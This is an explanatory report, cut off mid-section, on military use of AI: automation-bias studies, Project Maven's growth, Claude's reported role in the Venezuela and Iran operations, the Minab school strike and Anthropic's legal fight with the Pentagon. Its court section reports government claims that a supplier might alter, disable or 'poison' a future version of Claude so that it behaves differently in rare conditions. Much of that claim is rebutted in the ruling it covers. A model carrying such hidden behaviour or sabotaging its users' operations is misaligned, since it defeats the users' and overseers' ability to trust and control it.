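Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the software gave no alert. People can also err by trusting software too little. Kahn and colleagues recount how the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone on board, although the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. Training officers to distrust every recommendation would therefore also lead to mistakes.

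*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested automation bias by having 135 participants decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemy or ally. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it had been. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their initial answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed, which is little better than guessing.

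Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to imitate military procedure. The participants had only a fleeting memory to go on and never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so it was fairly sensible of them to listen to a second opinion. An analyst using Maven can replay the video and consult other sensors, so the experiment is better evidence about people who have no time or means to check than about targeting staff in general.

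Kahn and colleagues tested people closer to the job, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets did a target identification task, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. They were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit for a survey that took about 12 minutes, so the study cannot show how they would behave in the tenth hour of a night shift. The researchers also say they cannot prove military training caused the difference.

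Research outside the military suggests that motivation affects automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four without it, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Targeting staff are experts with strong reasons to care, so they should be less prone to the bias than online workers.

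But better software can make automation bias worse. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors of this kind when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A soldier who used Maven in Somalia had to check everything because most detections were wrong, but a user whose last 500 detections were right would have much less reason to study the next one. In a passage Kraus quotes from Manson's book, one officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with Maven's algorithm in quick succession.

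Maven's defenders reply that the software gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are an impression, and he has a stake in the project, but they show how Maven could improve both speed and care. At that ratio, an analyst who spent an hour on a target would have had less than two minutes to analyse it. If software did all the collecting, she could spend five minutes analysing each target and still cover 12 an hour.

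Before Maven, analysts could spend 16 hours a day watching drone video, and Stanley also said they got tired and distracted and missed things. He is surely right, but approving hundreds of yellow boxes is also monotonous, and a tired person can do it without looking closely.

Maven should be compared with the people who did the work before it, who also made terrible mistakes. In 2021, a US drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later argued that they would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner, though no one can know that.

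Whether Maven leads to more or less checking depends largely on how commanders use the time it saves. They can ask staff to spend five minutes on each of 12 targets or one minute on each of 60. The figures officials publicise measure speed and the number of targets, which gives staff a reason to choose more targets.

The Pentagon could test this by inserting false detections into an exercise and counting how many the analysts catch at different speeds. If they catch as many at 60 targets an hour as at 12, the defenders are right. If they catch fewer, human approval provides less protection as the pace rises. The rate at which analysts reject the software's suggestions would not be enough to tell, because a low rate could mean either that the model is rarely wrong or that the analysts aren't checking its suggestions.

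Some evidence suggests that users stay alert. According to Probasco, soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. But they were testing a new system with engineers on hand. Records from real operations would be more informative, especially if analysts compared the time spent on each approval with what the strike actually hit. Maven can already store assessments of strike damage, but the public is unlikely to see them soon because Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, as Kraus notes.

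### From experiment to permanent programme

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). A year later, the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command used the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

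Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, linked the latest increase to the war with Iran. The war may have given people a new reason to sign up, but the number of users was already growing at least as fast, in percentage terms, without it. Palantir claimed that the number had been doubling every six months for more than two years, and the growth up to January fits that pace. The next doubling took about eight months.

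On March 9, 2026, early in the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said this status is as permanent as a Pentagon programme can get. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all its services.

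Feinberg wrote that Maven would help US forces "detect, deter, and dominate our adversaries". This argument probably made little difference to the decision. The Pentagon had nearly tripled the contract's ceiling ten months earlier, and Manson told DefenseScoop that the order continued work already under way, though the administration wanted it to go much faster. Probasco told the same publication that the new status was not strictly necessary, but would signal to the services that they should organise training and maintenance. The war and the language of rivalry may have affected the timing, but Maven's popularity with its users is enough to explain why the Pentagon kept it.

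Probasco also thinks Maven grew so fast because it had very little structure, and worries that a formal programme could stifle it. Feinberg argued that the change would bring rigorous testing and clear accountability. Both could be right, since the informality that let engineers fix problems within weeks also made it harder for outsiders to establish who was responsible for them. A former defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) suspected that the rush had left security flaws in the system.

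The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a companion system for managing battles. That is a large request for one year, even for two systems, considering that the ceiling of Palantir's contract was meant to last until 2029.

Maven is also spreading beyond targeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now uses the platform for data on logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgets, and that Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. DefenseScoop reported that the Marine Corps has told its units to file situation reports through an app that will run inside Maven. One platform is more convenient than several, but as the older systems disappear, commands have a harder time leaving Maven or checking its output against anything else. A former official warned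 that if Maven becomes the military's central command platform, the Pentagon could be tied to Palantir for a decade.

The spread into logistics partly reflects a limit on what faster targeting can do. Maven can help a small staff find targets faster than factories can replace the missiles used on them. Edwards reported that Stanley said the war with Iran had shown that the Pentagon needed a better view of its munitions stocks. In September Stanley said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of data, but not yet at working out what it would need for a war of 90 or 180 days.

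## Venezuela and Iran: frontier AI in operations abroad

On January 3, 2026, US forces bombed sites around Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. On February 28, the United States and Israel began a far larger air campaign against Iran. According to press reports, the US military used Claude in both operations. Critics who say frontier AI makes it easier to use force abroad can cite these operations, but much of the evidence about them is secret or comes from anonymous sources.

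### The capture of Maduro

The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-February that the military had used Claude in the raid, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. It cited people familiar with the matter. Axios added that the military had used the model during the operation as well as in preparing for it, but could not establish what the model did. Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in any particular operation, and said that all use had to comply with its usage policy. (CSIS's explainer on Maven dates the raid to February, perhaps because the reports about Claude came out that month.)

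Claude's involvement is therefore plausible, but its role is unknown. It may have summarised intelligence or helped with satellite images, as it did elsewhere, but that is only an inference.

The raid probably didn't depend on a language model. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it followed months of planning and rehearsal and involved more than 150 aircraft. Software that cuts days of preparation to minutes is least useful to a force that has months to prepare for one target. A model could still have helped during the raid by summarising reports as they came in. Hegseth issued his "AI-first" strategy six days after the raid, so it can't explain the operation.

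### Thirteen thousand targets

Officials have said more on the record about Iran. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, over 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to a White House count cited by Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The count included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Admiral Cooper said on March 11 that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, but he named no product in the remarks Klare quotes.

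Reporters have supplied most of the detail about what the tools did. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says the Washington Post reported in March that Maven, with AI built into it, generated and prioritized targets. Klare writes that, with Claude merged into Maven, commanders could ask for lists of targets such as radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The day before the war began, the administration had ordered the government to stop using Claude, but the military could not remove it that quickly.

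Klare describes what the system could do, not how Central Command's staff used it on a given day. Their reliance on Maven is well established, and there is good reason to think they used Claude within it, but no one has published evidence that connects a particular strike to something Claude wrote.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on accounts from officials who took part in the Pentagon's unreleased review and from more than two dozen other people. These sources put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

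Other counts differ somewhat. Drop Site News found at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a figure of at least 175 in March. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, says three missiles hit the compound while between 170 and 264 students were there.

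The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that was once part of the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's sources said commercial images showed the walls and separate entrances by about 2017. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted buildings, a football pitch and markings for children's games.

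An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which kept listing the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Zee News adds that analysts reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct the main entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both the old targeting database, MIDB, and its planned replacement, MARS. The move to MARS is behind schedule, and the agency did not address the delay when Bloomberg asked about it, according to The Decoder.

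The New York Times found that targeting staff also relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, as The Free Press Journal recounts. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch. Either the images were older than the Times was told, or they showed the building and nobody recognised it as a school. The second explanation would be more worrying, because newer images alone would not have helped.

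In the last days of February, the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. The officials told Bloomberg that this order left less time to finalise targets. The site was entered into Maven with its old label and became a recommended target for the first day. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders usually review a target, and any of them could have asked for the site to be checked again. Investigators found that the people involved remained highly confident that it was a military site.

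Militaries sometimes have to strike quickly, for example when a missile launcher is about to fire. That urgency doesn't apply to a building that has stood in the same place for a decade. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing", especially when a country chooses to start the operation.

Hegseth had also cut the staff who assess the risk to civilians. According to the officials, he reduced these teams by roughly 90 per cent across the Pentagon, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, but the rules did not require a review, and the full team might not have reviewed it either. Ten people working around the clock for a day could have spent about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could have spent less than a minute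 and a half. Preparation takes longer than a day, but a team of ten could at least have started with the sites closest to homes and schools.

### What part did AI play?

The officials said some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. It did not, and automation bias would explain why nobody looked further. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

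Palantir's defence appears to be right about the contract, since people familiar with it told Bloomberg that the government was responsible for the data. But users had come to expect otherwise, and a company that sells software for choosing targets should want to know what its users believe the software checks. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to Hindustan Times. If Palantir could build them within months, the military could probably have had them before the war by asking.

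Officials told The New York Times in March that the mistake was probably "human error in wartime" and unlikely to have come from new technology. Bloomberg's sources later blamed several things, including too much reliance on AI. These accounts can both be true, because some people failed to correct the database and others trusted software to make up for it. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or that any AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

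No language model is known to have had a role in choosing this target. The false label was years older than Claude. Because Claude ran inside Maven, it may have helped rank the site or draft the plan that included it, but this is speculation. A language model might also have prevented the strike. The 2019 warning was a written note, and language models are good at finding a relevant note among thousands of documents, but someone would first have had to connect the two systems. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want Maven to compare its entries with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person.

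The strongest case against AI at Minab is about scale. If one target entry in 1,000 is wrong and nobody catches the errors, a force that strikes 1,000 targets will make one such mistake on average, and a force that strikes 13,000 will make 13. If faster software lets a force strike twice as many targets, but its hurried staff miss twice as many errors per target, the number of mistakes rises fourfold. Better software could offset this by catching more errors than the extra speed lets through, but at Minab the military had the speed before it had the tools for checking.

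The officials who spoke to Bloomberg may have had reasons to stress some failures over others. Someone who opposed the staff cuts would be likely to mention them, and someone who had approved the target might prefer to talk about software. The review would help settle this because its investigators examined computer logs and targeting records.

### The investigations and Washington's response

*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault for the strike. Bloomberg later learned that some Pentagon staff had known within hours. President Trump first blamed Iran, then told Fox News in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

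In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission ruled out the possibility that a missile aimed at the base next door had gone astray, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

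The mission found that American forces meant to hit the school building, but not that they knew it was full of children. It accused them of recklessness, meaning that they were aware of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and went ahead without proper checks. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, says that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school, which is easy to misread as saying that American forces knew children were inside.

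The mission also says that the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Retellings of Bloomberg's account omit this and attribute the strike to the site's old label. Both explanations may be true. But if there was a specific tip about a commander, the old database is a weaker excuse, because a new report about a building is an obvious reason to re-examine it.

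The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and AI may raise that standard. A staff would need several days to check 1,000 buildings against a public map by hand. If a program can do it in an hour, a commander has much less excuse for skipping the check. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the preliminary findings showed a violation that could not be called "a blameless mistake".

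The White House said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and accused the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of anti-American bias. In the same report, the mission also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity over its violent crackdown on protests, so its criticism is not directed only at the United States (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). The mission is not a court, so its finding does not establish anyone's guilt. The mission also blamed the United States for a second strike that day, on a sports hall in Lamerd, in which it said 22 civilians died. Central Command denies carrying out that strike.

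Cooper told Congress in May that the Pentagon's inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest but had not settled on a date, according to sources cited in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Both chambers' defence bills would force the report's release.

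On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven helped identify the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the inquiry continued. Officials say the inquiry was nearly finished for months, yet it has kept Congress from learning what the software did while lawmakers were deciding what rules to write for it.

### How AI might make force easier to use

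The critics' larger worry is that AI lowers the threshold for using force abroad at all. There are several ways this could happen.

AI could reduce the staff needed for each strike, as Maven seemed to do in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. But a shortage of planners has rarely kept an American president out of a war. In 1991 the US-led coalition flew more than 100,000 sorties against Iraq in 43 days without such software, and in 2003 the United States found the more than 2,000 people it needed for a targeting cell and invaded Iraq. A shortage of planners could matter more to a country with a small general staff, though that country would still need the missiles, tankers and bases to reach a distant enemy. For the United States, the more likely effect of needing fewer people per operation is having enough staff to run a second one.

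A more serious possibility is that Maven shortened preparation. Suppose that without it, Central Command could have properly prepared only 300 targets by February 28. Cooper would have had to tell the White House to accept a smaller attack or wait. Delay gives allies and members of Congress time to object and analysts time to find errors. If Maven let him promise 1,000 targets on the date the president wanted, it removed a reason to wait. This fits what Bloomberg's sources said about the order to attack, but none is reported to have said the attack would have been impossible without Maven.

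AI might also lead a government to expect fewer losses, for example by finding an enemy's missile launchers before they can fire. The Iran war provides little evidence for this. On March 1 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. The Army's investigation called the wider Iranian assault the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The Pentagon had moved most of its people out of Kuwait before the war, so it evidently expected retaliation and went ahead anyway. Tomahawk missiles do keep American pilots out of danger, but the Navy fired them at Iraq in 1991, long before frontier AI.

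Finally, AI could put finished plans in front of a president sooner. A leader may find it easier to approve an attack that is ready than to ask for one that will take months to design. But the US military had already kept target lists for years, which is how a site in Minab came to have an obsolete label. AI can keep such lists up to date and quickly turn them into plans. That may have more effect on how long a war lasts than on whether it starts. In earlier air campaigns, planners could run short of good targets, which was a natural moment to ask whether to stop. That moment may not come if software produces a new list minutes after each strike.

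Speed also matters because some legal limits are measured in days. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw forces after 60 days unless Congress approves the war, though presidents have disputed it. US forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. A military that works faster can do much more before the president needs approval to continue.

### What armed drones did to the threshold

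Armed drones are the closest precedent, because people made the same argument about them. They argued that a government would be more willing to attack if it could do so without risking a pilot. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 strikes, mostly by drones, in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under President George W. Bush and 563 under President Obama.

That is a tenfold rise, but it has other possible causes. The military had more drones by then, and Obama wanted to fight al-Qaeda without large ground forces. The later record also fits the theory poorly. Strikes in Pakistan fell from more than 100 in 2010 to three in 2016 because policy changed, although drones had not become worse or more dangerous to use.

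Survey experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can vary the weapon and hold the rest of a scenario fixed. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke did this with American participants in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) and found that drones affected support for military action in ways that depended on the circumstances. But the participants were members of the public, and a president deciding whether to order a strike may care about other things.

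In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg describes an emerging consensus that drones make leaders more willing to start using force. He studied what happens next by having national security professionals play crisis games. Players who lost a drone escalated less than players who lost a crewed aircraft, presumably because nobody had died. So drones may cause more small uses of force and fewer large ones.

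In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann expected drones to matter for counterterrorism and for repression at home, but thought the drones of the time would have little effect on wars between states, which can shoot them down. By this reasoning, the threshold for using force falls most for operations that were already small and fairly safe.

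Targeting software should affect voters less than drones do. Drones keep pilots out of danger, and the public cares when pilots die, but few voters will know or care that Maven reduces the number of analysts in an office. If AI lowers the threshold for using force, it probably does so inside government, where survey experiments on the public would miss it, by changing what commanders say they can deliver and when.

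The reassuring part of the drone research also does not apply to Iran. Lin-Greenberg's players held back because no one dies when a drone is lost. In the Iran war, the software helped direct missiles at occupied buildings, and Iran had no such reason for restraint.

Libya shows how lower risk to troops can weaken a legal limit on war. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign there past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit without a vote in Congress. It argued that the campaign did not count as "hostilities" under the resolution, partly because American forces faced little danger. Drones were only part of the campaign, and the argument would have worked for any weapon that kept Americans safe. But the administration itself gave low risk as a reason, which is better evidence of the link than a correlation would be.

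### Would the operations have happened anyway?

The main reply to the critics is that Trump attacked Venezuela and Iran for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States had indicted Maduro in 2020, bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and been striking boats near Venezuela since September 2025. Its hostility to both governments predated useful language models. On this view, AI changed only the pace and scale of the attacks.

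The reply is convincing about the decision to start either operation. Those who claim that AI tipped the decision have to show it, and so far no public record shows that anyone in the White House chose either operation because AI had made it easier. The president had already bombed Iran once and did not need AI to consider doing it again.

Even if AI changed only the tempo and scale of the attack, those changes matter a great deal. Attacking 1,000 targets in a day is a much greater use of force than attacking 100, even if the president would have ordered an attack regardless. The Minab site was on a first-day list that planners drew up in a hurry. A slower or smaller opening might have left it off the list or given someone time to find the 2019 note.

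Success may also make leaders more willing to use force again. In early December Trump wrote that the United States had "won the war in Venezuela in one day" and was beating Iran "without even using major force", according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). He credited a naval blockade, which had turned back 163 commercial ships, and did not mention AI. Blockades are an old way to project power and depend mostly on having a navy. But a president who believes that force is quick and easy has less reason to avoid it, and AI could encourage that belief if officials keep promoting the time it saves.

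The cuts to civilian-harm staff and the delayed report, neither of which requires AI, probably did more to lower the threshold for strikes than anything Palantir or Anthropic built. The cuts and the delay made it less likely that anyone would object before a strike or be held accountable for a mistake afterwards.

The most useful evidence on the power-projection question would be the options commanders gave the president in February. If they offered a smaller or later attack and he turned it down, AI mattered less than his own preferences. If they told him that 1,000 targets by February 28 was possible only with Maven, the critics' argument has real support. The two defence bills would compel the release of reports on civilian harm, but those reports may not include what commanders advised the president.

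## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

On February 27, 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Days later Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The finding lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier's products from defence contracts. Anthropic challenged it in two courts. A judge in California ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

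### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that neither side disputed. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic until the last week of February 2026.

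Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon banned the two uses throughout this period. It allowed many others, including offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development. The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

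The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", which Hegseth's January memorandum later made a general requirement. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael.

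Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He objected to mass surveillance partly because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but mainly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold thousands of scattered records about the people of a city. No staff could turn them into a profile of every resident, but a model might do it in an afternoon.

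These reasons aren't equally strong coming from a supplier. Anthropic knows better than its customers where Claude fails, and the Pentagon could test the company's claim about weapons. The objection to surveillance is a view about what the law should be, and an AI company has no special authority on that. As models improve, the limit on weapons might become unnecessary, but the objection to surveillance becomes more pressing.

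### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might force it to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence.

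Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth followed with a post accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

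Taken literally, this part of Hegseth's order would have stopped a caterer on a naval base from using Claude to write menus. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for it, but agencies and companies had to decide immediately what to do. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has no military role, dropped Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express concern, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

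The formal paperwork came after the announcement. On Monday, March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the danger Anthropic posed, and on March 3 Hegseth signed the designation. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and said they were "very close". On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

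### Does a supplier's refusal amount to a veto?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a private company should not be able to stop a lawful military operation. Anthropic's two limits leave room for dispute, even though they sound clear. Suppose a soldier launches a group of drones at an area where enemy vehicles are gathering, and software on each drone chooses which vehicle to attack. Anthropic might call that a fully autonomous weapon and the Pentagon might not, and a commander can't wait for lawyers from both sides to agree.

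Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. Anthropic may have thought it was being flexible by offering exceptions, while a general would hear that he had to ask a company for permission.

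A government lawyer also told a court that Anthropic might go beyond objecting and alter its software so that it no longer worked as the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

Anthropic answers that declining a job does not prevent someone else from doing it. A shipyard that won't build submarines can't stop the Navy from getting them elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many suppliers to choose from.

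This answer is weaker when the buyer can't leave quickly. Michael has said that the Pentagon relied on a single model, and replacing it took months. During those months, a refusal by Anthropic could have left the military without a substitute. But the Pentagon was in that position because it had relied on one supplier, and it could get out by buying from others.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon, though the Pentagon could reply that Anthropic would have given up very little by accepting a clause that allowed only lawful uses. Both arguments hold only if everyone agrees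 on what the law permits and the law does not change. Anthropic doubted that the law would keep up with the technology, while the Pentagon did not want a supplier interpreting the limits.

Under either argument, the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, and Lin said it was free to choose its suppliers. The legal dispute was about whether Hegseth could also exclude Anthropic, as a danger to national security, from other contractors' work.

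### Two laws with different wording

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. The older, 10 U.S.C. 3252, arose from Congress's concern in 2010 that global supply chains exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. The newer, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let an official exclude a supplier from sensitive work without the usual procedure for debarring a contractor.

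| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person or adversary might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
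| Ruling in 2026 | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, September 25 |

Michael accused Anthropic of shopping for a friendly court in California, Vincent reported. Whether or not that was true, Anthropic had a legal reason to file the second case in Washington. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 act lets an excluded supplier seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

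On March 26 Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and the designation under the older law. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the newer law.

### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin ruled that the older law covers covert attacks, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not a covert attack. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not permit. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying an earlier version of the law described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

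The technical case against Anthropic also weakened during the lawsuit. In his memorandum, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The installed model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

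The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. The fear has some basis, since tests of an AI model can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this way than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in that the government did not trust it.

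Lin found several faults in the procedure. The law requires the secretary to consider milder measures and tell Congress why they would not work, and she found no sign that Hegseth had done so. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Anthropic received no warning of the case against it and no chance to answer before Trump and Hegseth announced their measures, and she held that this violated its right to due process.

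Her most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

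The government's reply was quite strong. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the measures came only after Anthropic refused the contract term. The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently.

Lin rejected this because the limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic security clearances and praised Claude. The change was that the argument became public. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media the day after Amodei's statement, before anyone had written the risk assessment. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First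 Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban.

### Why the Pentagon won in Washington

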